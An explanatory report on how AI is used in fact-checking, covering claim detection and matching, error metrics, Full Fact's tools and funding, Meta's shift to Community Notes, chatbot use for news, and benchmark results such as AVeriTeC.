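# AI in fact-checking and information literacy tools, and the risks for the public

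## What fact-checking tools do and how their errors are counted

Fact-checking means finding out whether a specific claim is true and publishing the answer with the evidence. Magazines have long employed people to check articles before they go to print. Public fact-checkers, such as PolitiFact and Snopes in the United States, Full Fact in Britain and the fact-checking desks of the news agency AFP, instead check claims already made in speeches, viral posts or forwarded messages. Their published judgement is called a fact-check.

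Software has helped fact-checkers for about a decade. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, describes how Facebook and Twitter used algorithms in the late 2010s and early 2020s to pick out articles that might be false, which outside fact-checkers then verified. Language models, the AI systems that write the answers in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok, have since made it possible to automate verification too. Automated fact-checking tools now range from programs that list claims for journalists to check, to chatbots that give their own verdicts. The final verdict may come from a professional, a crowd of users who rate one another's corrections, or the software itself.

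### From a claim to a verdict

Suppose a woman says in a video circulating on Facebook that microwaving vegetables destroys all their vitamins. She also says that she threw out her microwave last week and that microwaved broccoli tastes of nothing. A fact-checker starts by picking out the statements that can and should be checked, a step known as claim detection. Here, only the statement about vitamins qualifies, because what she did with her microwave matters little to other people and the comment about broccoli is an opinion.

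Rumours come back, so the next step is claim matching, which means looking for an existing fact-check that already covers the claim, usually in different words. For the video, an old article on whether "microwaves kill the nutrients in your food" would be a match, but one on whether microwaving leftovers leaves bacteria alive would not, even though it shares most of its keywords with the video.

If nothing matches, the checker gathers evidence. They might look for laboratory studies that measured vitamins before and after cooking, call a nutrition scientist, and check whether whoever made the video has something to gain, such as by selling steam cookers. Heat breaks down some vitamin C whatever the cooking method, and boiling also washes vitamins into the water. Microwaving is quick and needs little water, so it often preserves more vitamins than boiling does.

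The checker then sums up the finding in a verdict, such as true, false, misleading or not enough evidence, depending on the organisation's scale. "All their vitamins" is plainly wrong, so "false" seems fair, but a colleague might prefer "misleading" because some vitamins are lost. Finally, the checker publishes an article and, where the platform allows it, a label or note appears under the video.

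Software can do any of these steps, and a mistake in an early one carries through to the end. If claim detection misses the vitamin sentence, nobody checks it. A bad match can attach a verdict that was correct for an old claim to a different claim.

### Lateral reading and language models

Most people who see the video will never read a fact-check of it, so they have to rely on their own information literacy, the ability to find, judge and use information, including judging who is behind a source. One such skill is lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what other sources say about it before trusting it. The video contains only what its maker chose to include, such as the confident voice, the chart and perhaps a white coat, but a viewer who searches for the account's name in a new tab may find the cooker shop within a minute, without knowing anything about vitamins.

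Asking a chatbot looks similar, since it also means consulting something outside the video, but the chatbot finds and weighs the sources and the person receives the result. The quality of that result depends on how the system produces it.

Engineers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. The model learns a great deal about the world because facts help it predict text, as knowing that vitamin C dissolves in water helps with sentences about cooking. But it is trained to produce likely text, and a false sentence can be likely. If thousands of web pages repeat a myth about microwaves, that myth is a likely answer to a question about them. When the training text contained little on a subject, the model can still make up a plausible figure or study title. Companies train their models further to answer accurately and admit uncertainty, which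 reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. False sentences have the same grammar and tone as true ones, so readers cannot easily tell them apart.

Retrieval is the usual remedy. The system searches the web or a fixed collection and gives the model the question and the passages it finds, and the model writes its answer from those passages. This also brings in events that happened after training, but it helps little when nobody has yet published anything reliable. Cameron Martel, who studies misinformation at Johns Hopkins University, told Glauser that AI is good at answering often-repeated myths and weak on breaking news. Retrieval also adds sources of error. The search may return the cooker shop's own page, or a sound study that the model then misreads.

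### Two errors, and how to count them

A checking tool can fail the public by passing a false claim as true or by rejecting a true one. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, call the corresponding mistakes in people's beliefs incorrect acceptance (believing something inaccurate) and incorrect rejection (doubting something accurate). Either can do damage, and a parent who rejects a true warning about a contaminated baby formula is worse off than one who believes the microwave video.

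Fact-checkers have concentrated on false claims. A 2023 count cited by Wack and Warren found that only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes's gave a verdict of "true" or "mostly true". The public may need help identifying true news as well, since a meta-analysis of 67 experimental articles, which Wack and Warren also cite, found that people recognised true news less well than false news. The focus on false claims also affects tests of automated tools, because researchers often build those tests from published fact-checks.

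Those tests often use four measures. For example, a tool might check 20 posts about food, 5 of which are false. It flags 4 posts as false and is right about 3.

- Precision is the share of the tool's flags that are correct: 3 out of 4, or 75%.
- Recall is the share of the false posts that the tool found: 3 out of 5, or 60%.
- Macro F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that averages performance over all the verdict labels, so that rare labels count as much as common ones. For each label, F1 combines precision and recall into one number (twice their product, divided by their sum). Here it comes to 0.67 for "false" and 0.90 for "true", which gives a macro F1 of 0.78.
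- Discernment describes people, not tools. It is how much more a person believes true items than false ones.

Macro F1 gives a low score to a program that is usually right only because it always picks the most common label. On PolitiFact's archive, a program that answered "not true" to everything would be right 89% of the time but useless. Its F1 would be about 0.94 for "not true" and 0 for "true", so its macro F1, the average of the two, would be only 0.47.

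Measuring discernment, the gap between readers' belief in true headlines and their belief in false ones, helps avoid a similar mistake in judging what a tool does for its users. If readers believe 60% of true headlines and 40% of false ones, their discernment is 20 points. A tool that lowers belief in the false headlines to 30% without changing belief in the true ones raises discernment to 30 points. If it also lowers belief in the true headlines to 50%, discernment is still 20 points, and readers have only become more suspicious. In survey experiments that Wack and Warren cite, fact-checks and media literacy lessons lowered belief in false information but also made factual information seem less credible.

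Precision, the share of a tool's flags that are correct, depends on how common false posts are, and test results often obscure this. If a tool catches 90% of false posts and wrongly flags 10% of true ones, then in a feed of 1,000 posts, 50 of them false, it flags 45 false posts and 95 true ones. Fewer than a third of those 140 flags are correct. In a test where half the posts were false, 90% of the same tool's flags would be correct.

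| | 50 of 1,000 posts false | 500 of 1,000 posts false |
|---|---|---|
| False posts flagged | 45 | 450 |
| True posts flagged | 95 | 50 |
| All flags | 140 | 500 |
| Precision | 32% | 90% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |

To reach 90% precision in the first feed, the tool could wrongly flag only 5 of the 950 true posts, or one in 190. Accuracy is also a poor guide, because the tool classifies 900 of the 1,000 posts correctly, while a tool that never flagged anything would classify 950 correctly.

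How much this matters depends on who acts on the flags. A professional who reads the 140 flagged posts to find 45 false ones still saves a lot of time compared with reading all 1,000. If the flags go straight onto the posts as public labels, 95 people see a warning on something true they wrote.

### Why agreement between human checkers sets the yardstick

All these scores depend on an answer key, which in fact-checking is a set of human verdicts. Two careful checkers can read the same studies and disagree, with one calling the microwave claim false and the other calling it misleading. A tool that answers "misleading" is then marked right against one verdict and wrong against the other, so part of its measured error is disagreement between people.

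Researchers therefore compare how often a machine agrees with human checkers to how often the checkers agree with one another. Wack and Warren report from earlier work that three professionals hired to rate the same posts matched each other only 59.3% of the time. A machine that matched a professional's verdict 60% of the time would therefore be about as consistent with professionals as they were with each other.

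In their own study, two people and Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, labeled the verdict in each of 100 chatbot replies as true, false, mixed or declined. The two people agreed on 84% of the replies, and Claude agreed with each of them on 74%. Some of that agreement is luck, because people who guess will sometimes choose the same label. A statistic called kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning agreement no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.76 between the two people and about 0.6 between Claude and each of them. Where both people had chosen "true" or "false", they agreed 99% of the time. Nearly all the disagreements were over whether a reply counted as "mixed".

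Equal agreement rates can reflect very different mistakes. Human checkers may disagree mostly over borderline labels, while a machine with the same agreement rate may occasionally label a clear falsehood true. Agreement also doesn't prove that a verdict is correct, because checkers who rely on the same sources can all be wrong.

### Meta's change of policy and the turn to chatbots

How well these tools work matters more now that Meta, the largest social media company, has withdrawn from professional fact-checking in the United States. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, used to have independent organisations check posts. In January 2025 it announced that it would wind down the programme in the United States. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that from 7 April there would be "no new fact checks and no fact checkers" (PPC Land, 2025).

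Community Notes replaced the programme. Under this system, which Meta adopted from X, users write short corrections and other users' ratings decide which ones everyone sees. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, a note appears only if people who have disagreed in past ratings agree that it is helpful, and it does not reduce the post's reach. Meta has begun testing the system in 16 Latin American countries and intends to move away from fact-checkers there once it is confident in the results. Until then, fact-checking continues there and the public sees no notes, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America*. Meta plans no change in other countries for now. Its Oversight Board, which it set up to review its content decisions, considers notes an insufficient replacement for fact-checking and wants Meta to keep both,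 The Straits Times reported in *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

Meta defends Community Notes by saying that it labels twice as many American posts a day with notes as it did with fact-checks. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that 3.0% of the Instagram posts AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 carried a note, compared with 20.5% on X. Posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines. AFP is a single organisation and Meta's system is newer than X's, so the gap may narrow, but so far Meta's volunteers are mostly writing notes on posts other than those AFP checks. In *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 published notes in the month before the 2026 midterm elections and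 found that about a quarter were on American politics. Many offered opinions or unneeded context, but some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta's fact-checkers had not been allowed to flag.

Glauser reports that in experiments led by Martel with more than 14,000 Americans, fact-checkers' old warning labels cut belief in false headlines by nearly 28% and sharing by about 25%. Sharing fell by more than 16% even among people with little trust in fact-checkers.

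People have started to take their questions to chatbots. In the nine countries that the Reuters Institute surveyed for its *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, 38% of people had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% a year earlier (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*). The Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that about four in ten American adults search for information with chatbots and 13% get news from them. Checking claims is already a common use. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March survey of 1,000 American adults, 24% said they use chatbots to fact-check political information they saw online or heard from someone, while 56% said they never use chatbots for politics.

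Haner (2026) reports in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots Has Ticked Up* that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes. This figure leaves out errors that people didn't recognise, and some of what they took for errors may have been true.

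## Full Fact's software: AI that finds claims for human checkers

Full Fact, the British fact-checking charity, uses AI to search each day's news for claims and leaves the verdicts to its staff. It has worked on the software since 2016 and licenses it to other fact-checkers. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) explains that staff may ask a model who is claiming what in an article, or whether two claims mean the same thing, because the text contains the answer, but they never ask it whether a claim is true.

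The software collects newspaper articles, television, radio, podcasts, online videos, social media posts and Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament. On a typical weekday it processes about a third of a million sentences. Its material includes the weekly Prime Minister's Questions, where an MP might say, "I visited a police station last week. Crime rose 15% last year. Next year will be worse."

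The tools first transcribe speech, in real time if necessary. News Machines' *How Full Fact scales human fact checking with AI* describes a presidential debate in Liberia, streamed on Facebook for five hours, during which the software picked out claims for local journalists. If the software transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", every later step works on a claim the speaker never made, and a checker will notice only by playing the clip.

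The software then splits the transcript into sentences and processes each one separately. This works for "Crime rose 15% last year" but not for "It rose 15%", which is unclear without the sentence before it.

### Picking out the checkable sentences

Claim detection has to separate the middle sentence of the MP's speech from the other two. *Towards Automated Factchecking* (Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues, 2018) describes how Full Fact and two British universities built their first system for this. They began with the definition Full Fact's volunteers had used in the 2015 election, "an assertion about the world that can be checked", but found it too vague, so they wrote seven labels and asked people to choose one for each sentence.

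Eighty readers of Full Fact's newsletter labelled 6,304 sentences from the subtitles of 14 episodes of British political programmes, with up to five people labelling each sentence. The researchers kept the sentences on which a majority agreed, then reduced the seven labels to two, "claim" and "not a claim". The table shows how they grouped the labels, with invented examples. The last column gives the share of each type that the software labelled correctly when it had to choose among all seven.

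| Label | Example | Share of sentences | Counted as a claim | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a claim | "Thank you, Mr Speaker." | 55% | No | 90% |
| Other type of claim | "She voted against the bill." | 23% | No | 55% |
| Quantity | "Crime rose 15% last year." | 10% | Yes | 79% |
| Prediction | "Next year will be worse." | 4% | Yes | 27% |
| Personal experience | "I visited a police station." | 3% | No | 39% |
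| Correlation or causation | "Street lights cut burglary." | 3% | Yes | 13% |
| Law or rule | "Police must record every theft." | 2% | Yes | 4% |

To train the software, the researchers used a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find which patterns of numbers went with the label "claim". The trained software estimates the probability that a new sentence is a claim.

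With only two labels to choose from, the software had a precision of 88%, a recall of 80% (it missed one claim in five) and an F1 of 0.83. The researchers had added claims from Full Fact's archive to give the software more examples, which raised the share of claims in the test from 17% to 28%. If the software caught the same share of claims and wrongly flagged the same share of other sentences in the broadcast sentences alone, its precision there would be about 79%.

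The volunteers often disagreed on whether a sentence was a claim. Their agreement, corrected for chance as kappa is, was 0.53. Counting only quantities as claims would have raised this to 0.70, but the team kept the wider definition because Full Fact's checkers cared most about not missing anything.

The low scores for causal and legal claims come from small samples (107 and 78 sentences), and a mislabelled causal claim can still be recognised as a claim in the two-label version. But the weakness matters, because one of the paper's examples of a causal claim is "Tetanus vaccine causes infertility". The software is best at recognising sentences with numbers, so it suits economic statistics better than health rumours.

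The paper also compared the system with ClaimBuster, an American program from the mid-2010s trained on labelled sentences from televised debates. ClaimBuster relied on word counts, grammatical tags and names, and had an F1 of 0.79 in this test. It also had a different aim, which was to rank sentences by importance. Its developers asked labellers whether the public would want to know if a sentence was true. Full Fact's team left importance out, arguing that it was subjective and that fact-checkers should judge it.

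In 2019 Full Fact switched to BERT, a Google language model, which its engineers trained further on their own labelled sentences. According to Full Fact, this step now reduces hundreds of thousands of sentences a day to tens of thousands. It also removes predictions, which the 2018 system had counted as claims. Of the MP's three sentences, only the one about crime passes this step.

### Comparing a new claim with old fact-checks

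Claim matching should establish whether an existing fact check covers a new claim. Suppose Full Fact has already checked the claim that crime rose 5% in a particular year, and an MP says it rose 15% that year. Full Fact's *Towards a common definition of claim matching* (2021) defines two claims as matching if they have the same truth conditions, meaning that no possible state of the world makes one true and the other false. If crime rose 5%, the first claim is true and the MP's is false, so the two claims do not match.

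Software has no direct way to test truth conditions. It compares vectors instead, which are the lists of numbers that a language model produces for each sentence. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is higher the more nearly two vectors point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The length of a vector, |a|, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A result of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they have nothing in common. Vectors used in practice have hundreds of entries, but three are enough to show the problem.

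| Sentence | Invented vector | Similarity to "Crime rose 5%" |
|---|---|---|
| Crime rose 5% | (3, 4, 0) | 25 / (5 × 5) = 1.00 |
| Offences went up by a twentieth | (4, 3, 0) | 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
| Crime rose 15% | (3, 4, 1) | 25 / (5 × 5.10) = 0.98 |
| It rained all day | (4, −3, 0) | 0 / (5 × 5) = 0.00 |

The sentence with the wrong number scores higher than the true paraphrase. Models learn their vectors largely from the contexts words appear in, and "5%" and "15%" appear in much the same contexts, so changing only the figure in a sentence barely changes its vector. Any cut-off low enough to accept the paraphrase would also accept the false match.

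Names cause the same trouble, as in Full Fact's example of two sentences saying that inflation fell to 2%, one attributed to Boris Johnson and the other to Emmanuel Macron. Its engineers found that vectors alone often confused one person or place with another, so they added software that recognises names and a tool that tags parts of speech. *Searching News Media for Repeated Claims* (Corney, 2022) also lists a keyword score. A small neural network combines these signals into the probability of a match.

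The network learned from examples that the public labelled. Full Fact's *How thousands of helpers are training up our fact checking AI* (2022) reports that over 4,000 people helped to match 250,000 claims. Afterwards the software could connect a fact-check about cyclists "on either side of a vehicle" to a newspaper passage telling motorists that cyclists may pass them on the right and the left, a match the old version had missed. Numbers were still a problem. In a sentence about "one in five people" cutting their carbon footprint, a separate prototype for checking statistics tried to link "five" to "carbon". Full Fact has since added a generative model, which needs far fewer examples and so adapts more easily to other languages.

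Because matches are rare, even a good matcher can produce mostly false alerts. Full Fact's *Bad information ruins lives* (2021) puts the volume at 100,000 sentences a day, of which between none and ten repeat a claim Full Fact has checked. If software found all ten but wrongly flagged one in every thousand other sentences, only one alert in eleven would be right. That is workable because staff read the alerts before anyone asks for a correction.

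The software can also match a claim's wording perfectly and still attach an outdated verdict, because a claim can be true at one time and false at another. "Inflation is 2.5%", for example, had been true in five months of the ten years before 2021. When staff confirm that a claim has been repeated, they write to the politician or newspaper and ask for a correction. Full Fact obtained 74 corrections and clarifications in 2025, according to its *Annual Review 2025*, which does not give the number that began with a software alert.

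### Ranking by likely harm

Tens of thousands of checkable claims a day are still far too many for people to read. In May 2025 Full Fact introduced a two-stage system to shorten the list. Keyword lists pick out claims on subjects such as energy, asylum and health, and a generative model then helps score how worthwhile each one is to check. Each morning staff see the top claims, grouped by topic.

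Full Fact's published code for *PASTEL* shows how such a score works. The program asks Gemini, Google's language model, a series of yes/no questions about each sentence. One is "Could believing this claim harm someone's health?" and another is whether many people are likely to believe it. Each answer carries a weight, and the program adds up the weights to get a score. Engineers set the weights using sentences that already have scores, so the ranking reproduces the judgement behind those scores. In 2018, Full Fact's researchers left people to decide which claims were important, but the software now does part of this work.

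Full Fact's system also scores claims for harm, based on how wrong a claim is, how believable it sounds and how likely it is to make people act, as Nyariki (2025) reports in *The UK's fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections*. The idea comes from Peter Cunliffe-Jones, founder of the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, who compared 250 inaccurate claims to see how those that led to harm differed from similar ones that did not.

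Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, asks whether a claim creates a substantially false understanding, whether enough people believe it to cause a particular harm, and whether those people have the means and motive to act. How many people are enough depends on the harm. A boycott needs thousands of people to hurt a large company. Thousands of Americans believed that a Washington pizza restaurant hid a paedophile ring, but it took only one of them to attack it. A ranking that favours claims many people will believe can therefore place a claim too low when a single believer could cause the harm.

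The harm model is also hard to reconcile with Full Fact's rule against asking AI what is true. Cunliffe-Jones judges how false a claim is from the evidence in a fact-check. Software that ranks claims before anyone has checked them has no such evidence, so any estimate of "how wrong" a claim is amounts to a provisional verdict. That verdict is not published, but it affects which claims people check. Fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have tried the model since 2024, and University of Wisconsin-Madison researchers who studied one trial found that it helped to focus effort on urgent claims. Cunliffe-Jones says that independent researchers still need to compare the model's predictions with what happens.

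### What speeds up and what drops out of sight

The clearest gain from the software is coverage, because the 15 journalists writing Full Fact's fact-checks in 2025 could not follow every newspaper, podcast and parliamentary debate. In one case the software found vaccine misinformation in a two-hour podcast. In another it flagged a misreported study of prostate cancer screening, after which the study's author corrected the report and a newspaper corrected its story.

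Andy Dudfield, Full Fact's head of AI, told Computing (*Scaling up fact checking*) that the software had first identified the claims behind a quarter of Africa Check's published fact-checks. When 25 Arabic-speaking organisations tried the tools, many began monitoring events live for the first time, and they published over 200 articles about claims found that way. All this evidence comes from Full Fact and its partners. It shows that the tools are useful, but there was no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many of those claims the checkers would have found anyway.

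*Spotting the harmful needles in the haystack* reports that in one July, Full Fact's tools identified an average of 240,437 checkable items a day and narrowed them to several dozen. If that means 50, people saw about one item in 4,800. Full Fact published 643 fact-checks in 2025, fewer than two a day, so checkers with a shortlist of that length also reject most of what they see. But they know what they rejected and can explain why, whereas they never see the claims that the software drops.

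In 2018 Full Fact still had people watch whole programmes or read whole transcripts to avoid missing claims. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues looked at four live sessions and found that the software had detected every claim that checkers highlighted by hand. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the checkers' screen already showed the software's choices in bold, and some checkers had begun to read only those highlights when a subject was outside their field.

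Checking the discarded items for missed claims would take a lot of work. If staff read a random 1,000 of them and found nothing worth checking, as many as 0.3% of all discarded items could still plausibly be worth checking, which is about 720 a day.

The software's design leaves some gaps. A rumour on a subject that no keyword covers may never reach the ranking stage, and a personal story that implies a false cure may be discarded as uncheckable experience. The tools for fact-checking organisations work only in English, French and Arabic. They also work on sentences, while false material is increasingly pictures and video. *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated content now makes up nearly a quarter of everything Full Fact checks. A sentence classifier can't assess a fake photograph that has no caption. Full Fact has other ways to find such material, including posts that users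 flag to Meta, and these matter more as the share of images grows.

Human checking is slower but open to challenge. Checkers trace the source of a statistic and, where appropriate, give the person who made the claim a chance to reply. According to Full Fact's *How we use AI in our editorial work*, a person writes every fact-check and at least two senior colleagues review it. Full Fact wrote in early 2025 that no model could reliably judge truth, and models have improved much since then. Even if they became as accurate as Full Fact's staff, readers would still need someone to answer for mistakes.

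### Who uses the tools and who pays

Full Fact's counts of the organisations using its tools vary from year to year. Full Fact (2024) reported 45 organisations in 26 countries for 2024. In February 2025 it reported over 40 organisations in 30 countries, and in the annual review it reported 29 organisations in 14 countries for 2025 as a whole. In November 2025 Nyariki reported that more than 40 organisations in over 30 countries had used the tools, which appears to include past users. The lower count for 2025 may partly reflect the end of the Arabic pilot and a quieter year for elections. In November 2025 Full Fact also began offering subsidised licences to American newsrooms ahead of the midterm elections.

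Google paid for much of the software. From 2019 it supported the work with grants, and seven of its developers spent six months with Full Fact's team. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss* that Full Fact received more than £1 million of its £2.9 million income in 2024 from Google or from funds that Google supports, including £443,482 for the AI tools. On 16 October 2025 Full Fact (2025) announced that Google had ended or declined to renew all of this funding. Full Fact believes that Google wanted to please the American government.

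The accounts for 2025 do not yet show the full loss, because Full Fact had already received some of the money. Full Fact's *Funding* lists £360,000 from Google and its charitable fund that year, out of a total income of £3.05 million. A further £260,000 came through a European project to warn people about false stories before they spread. Google.org funds that project, according to Faktograf's *Prebunking at scale*. Meta and its British subsidiary contributed £407,000, mostly for checking posts on Meta's platforms. Together these sums were about a third of the year's income.

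Full Fact says that funders have no say in its editorial decisions, and it publishes the amounts they give, so outsiders can see who they are. The cut reduced its capacity. At the end of 2025 Full Fact eliminated 11 posts, about a quarter of its workforce, and Mark Frankel, its head of public affairs, told Tobitt that it was probably producing fewer fact-checks than a year earlier. It still owns and develops the software. A £400,000 grant from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation pays for a different project, a benchmark that tests chatbots, and Big Give's *Fighting misinformation* (2026), an appeal for Christmas donations, still refers to "significant income gaps".

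Income from software licences has not replaced the money Full Fact received from the platforms. It listed £10,822 in income from AI sales in 2023 and £93,474 in 2024, when the money came from the Arab journalism group behind the Arabic pilot. The 2025 list includes no income from AI sales. The most likely customers are other fact-checkers, many of which have lost funding from the same companies.

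Full Fact also depends on Google for technology. It can run BERT on its own computers, but the published code uses Gemini to answer the ranking questions, and Google hosts Gemini and can change or reprice it. Full Fact could switch to another company's model, but its engineers would have to test the ranking again. Replacing staff is harder. With fewer staff, the software can still produce several dozen claims every morning, but people check a smaller share of them.

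## From evidence to verdict: machines tested against professional fact-checks

Full Fact's software leaves the search for evidence and the verdict to people. Other systems take a claim, search for evidence and return a verdict that nobody reviews. Researchers test these systems by comparing their verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers on the same claims.

### How a program checks a claim on its own

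The simplest way to search for evidence on the MP's claim, "Crime rose 15% last year", is to use the claim itself as the query. Some systems instead have a language model write questions, such as "How many crimes did the police record last year?", and search for each one.

The program searches a collection of web pages or articles cut into short passages. Keyword search ranks the passages by the words they share with the query. The most common formula, BM25, gives each passage a score for every query word and adds the scores up:

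score for one word = rarity × (2.5 × f) / (f + 1.5 × (0.25 + 0.75 × L))

Here f is the number of times the word appears in the passage, and L is the passage's length divided by the average length. The other numbers are common settings. In a passage of average length, a word scores 1 × rarity if it appears once, 1.43 × rarity if it appears twice, and only 2.17 × rarity if it appears ten times, so each repetition adds less than the one before. "Crime" occurs in thousands of passages, so its rarity is lower than that of "15%".

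Keyword search can miss a passage that reads "recorded offences went up by about a seventh". Search by meaning can find it, because it compares the vectors of the query and the passage, as Full Fact's claim matching does. But it is just as weak on figures and also ranks "Crime rose 5%" highly. Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the two lists. A common method scores each passage 1 / (60 + its rank) in each list and adds the two scores. A passage that comes third in both lists scores 2/63, or 0.0317, so it ranks above a passage that comes first in one list and tenth in the other (1/61 + 1/70, or 0.0307).

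Another model then reads the claim together with each of the top passages and reorders the passages. This takes longer than comparing vectors, so the program does it only for a short list. In the system that Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues tested in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), each search returns up to 40 passages, and at most eight go to the judge, the language model that gives the verdict. The judge also marks each passage as supporting or refuting the claim, gives its confidence and writes a justification.

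Some systems then apply fixed rules to the judge's answer. Pavlíček and colleagues used four:

- A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage that the judge marked the same way with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- A verdict of "supported" also needs the judge to report that the evidence covers everything the claim asserts.
- If the passages point in opposite directions, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence", and that verdict needs passages on both sides.
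- If the claim contains a word such as "said", "announced" or "declared", the program calls the model again to check whether the passages establish who said what and when.

When an answer breaks a rule, the program replaces the verdict with "not enough information" to keep the system from making claims it cannot trace to a passage.

One search may not be enough to check a claim. For the invented claim "The founder of Acme was born in France", a program has to identify the founder before it can search for the town where that person was born, and then find which country the town is in. More elaborate systems search in several rounds, using a language model to identify what is still missing. Some are agents, which choose their own searches and when to stop.

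### AVeriTeC: a verdict counts only with its evidence

AVeriTeC (Automated Verification of Textual Claims) is a collection of real claims that fact-checking organisations have checked. For each claim, an annotator writes questions that would help check it, answers them from the fact-checking article and other sources, and chooses one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. A second annotator, who sees only the claim, questions and answers, also chooses a verdict. If the two disagree, another pair of annotators tries, and if they also disagree, the claim is left out.

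One claim is that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. The annotators' answers show that emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017 but rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018, so the verdict is "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking".

AVeriTeC's organisers have held contests in which teams test their systems on new claims. A correct verdict earns a point only if the system also found good enough evidence. In the 2025 contest, which Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, a language model split the annotators' evidence into single facts and counted how many the system's evidence supported. It had to support more than half. If it supported only two facts out of four, the system scored nothing for that claim, even with the right verdict.

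The organisers wanted systems that newsrooms could afford. Teams could use only models that anyone can download, running on one graphics card with 23 gigabytes of memory. Their systems had to average no more than a minute per claim and could not search the live web. For each of the 1,000 test claims, all from 2024, the organisers supplied about 1,000 web addresses, of which about 600 yielded readable text.

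Seven teams took part. The winning system, from the Czech Technical University, gave the right verdict with adequate evidence for only 33.2% of claims. The runner-up scored 27.1%, and the organisers' simple system scored 20.2%.

The 2025 winner's score isn't comparable with the much higher 63% that won the first contest a year earlier, reported in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The 2024 contest allowed large commercial models and compared evidence by its wording. When the organisers applied the old scoring to the 2025 entries, their own simple system came first and the actual winner fifth. The new scoring is better but still rough. Its correlation with human ratings of how much of the annotators' evidence a system had found was about 0.4, compared with close to zero for the old scoring.

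The winning system was one of the simplest. Ullrich and Drchal (2025), who built it, describe it in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*. It searches by meaning with the claim as the query, retrieves 40 passages and keeps ten that are relevant but differ from one another. It then gives these and the text around them, up to 60,000 characters in all, to a single language model, Qwen3, which has 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Ullrich and Drchal credit the result mainly to giving the model long stretches of text, whereas the organisers' own system used single sentences. In the pair's tests, GPT-4o, a widely used OpenAI model from 2024, did no better in the same system.

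Six of the seven teams' systems did worst on claims about numbers. The average score across the seven was 0.16 for these claims, compared with 0.30 for claims about events or properties. Full Fact's early claim-detection software was best at spotting claims about numbers, so a newsroom that combined the two kinds of tool would get a long list of statistical claims with poor verdicts on them. No system scored above 0.1 on claims whose verdict was "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". These made up only 6% of the test, while 72% of the claims were refuted, so a team lost little by never using the two rarer verdicts, and some teams never used them.

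AVeriTeC may also make the task easier than it is in a newsroom. Its rules require evidence that was available before the claim, but *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) found that, of the 2,232 annotator answers that could be dated reliably, 18.8% came from pages published after the claim. Such pages may already report that the claim is false. Newer tests try to prevent this. The search tool in *VeriTaS* (2026) discards pages that appeared after the claim, and in *LiveFact* (2026) a language model writes new claims from news reports.

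### When the evidence is there and the verdict is still wrong

When a system fails, the AVeriTeC score doesn't show whether it never found the evidence or found it and drew the wrong conclusion. Pavlíček and colleagues followed the evidence through their system to tell these failures apart. They used 100 AVeriTeC claims and 193 from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, two sets of claims that people wrote for testing against Wikipedia. The judge was a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, small enough to run on an ordinary workstation.

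They first made the search trivially easy. The Wikipedia collections held only about 50 passages each, all marked as evidence by annotators, and each AVeriTeC claim had a collection containing only its own questions and answers. Of the 293 claims, 228 had annotated evidence, and for 226 of those, one round of searching gave the judge all of it.

The final verdict was still wrong for 78 of the 293 claims. On claims with evidence, the most frequent mistake was answering "not enough information" when the annotators had marked the claim as supported or refuted. This happened for 34 claims, and for 33 of them the judge had the complete evidence. In 15 of those 33 cases the judge did not reach a decision, and in the other 18 a rule cancelled its decision.

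One FEVER claim was that Labor Day cannot honour what workers have done for the country's prosperity. The search returned a sentence saying that it does. The judge marked the sentence as refuting the claim and reached the same conclusion in its written reasoning, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. The program found no supporting passage for this verdict and changed it to "not enough information", so the final answer was wrong even though the search and the reasoning had been right.

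Five of the 18 cancelled decisions followed this pattern. In all five, a program that took the verdict from the judge's marks on the passages would have been right. The rule could detect the contradiction but could only withdraw the verdict.

The rule about reported speech did the most damage, cancelling ten verdicts, seven of which had been correct. The word "declared" triggered it on a claim about the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County. The phrase "35% of revenue goes to states" also triggered it, because the program treated "states" as a verb. On the AVeriTeC claims, the rules together reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65. Answering "refuted" every time would have produced 66 correct verdicts, but would have been wrong on every true claim.

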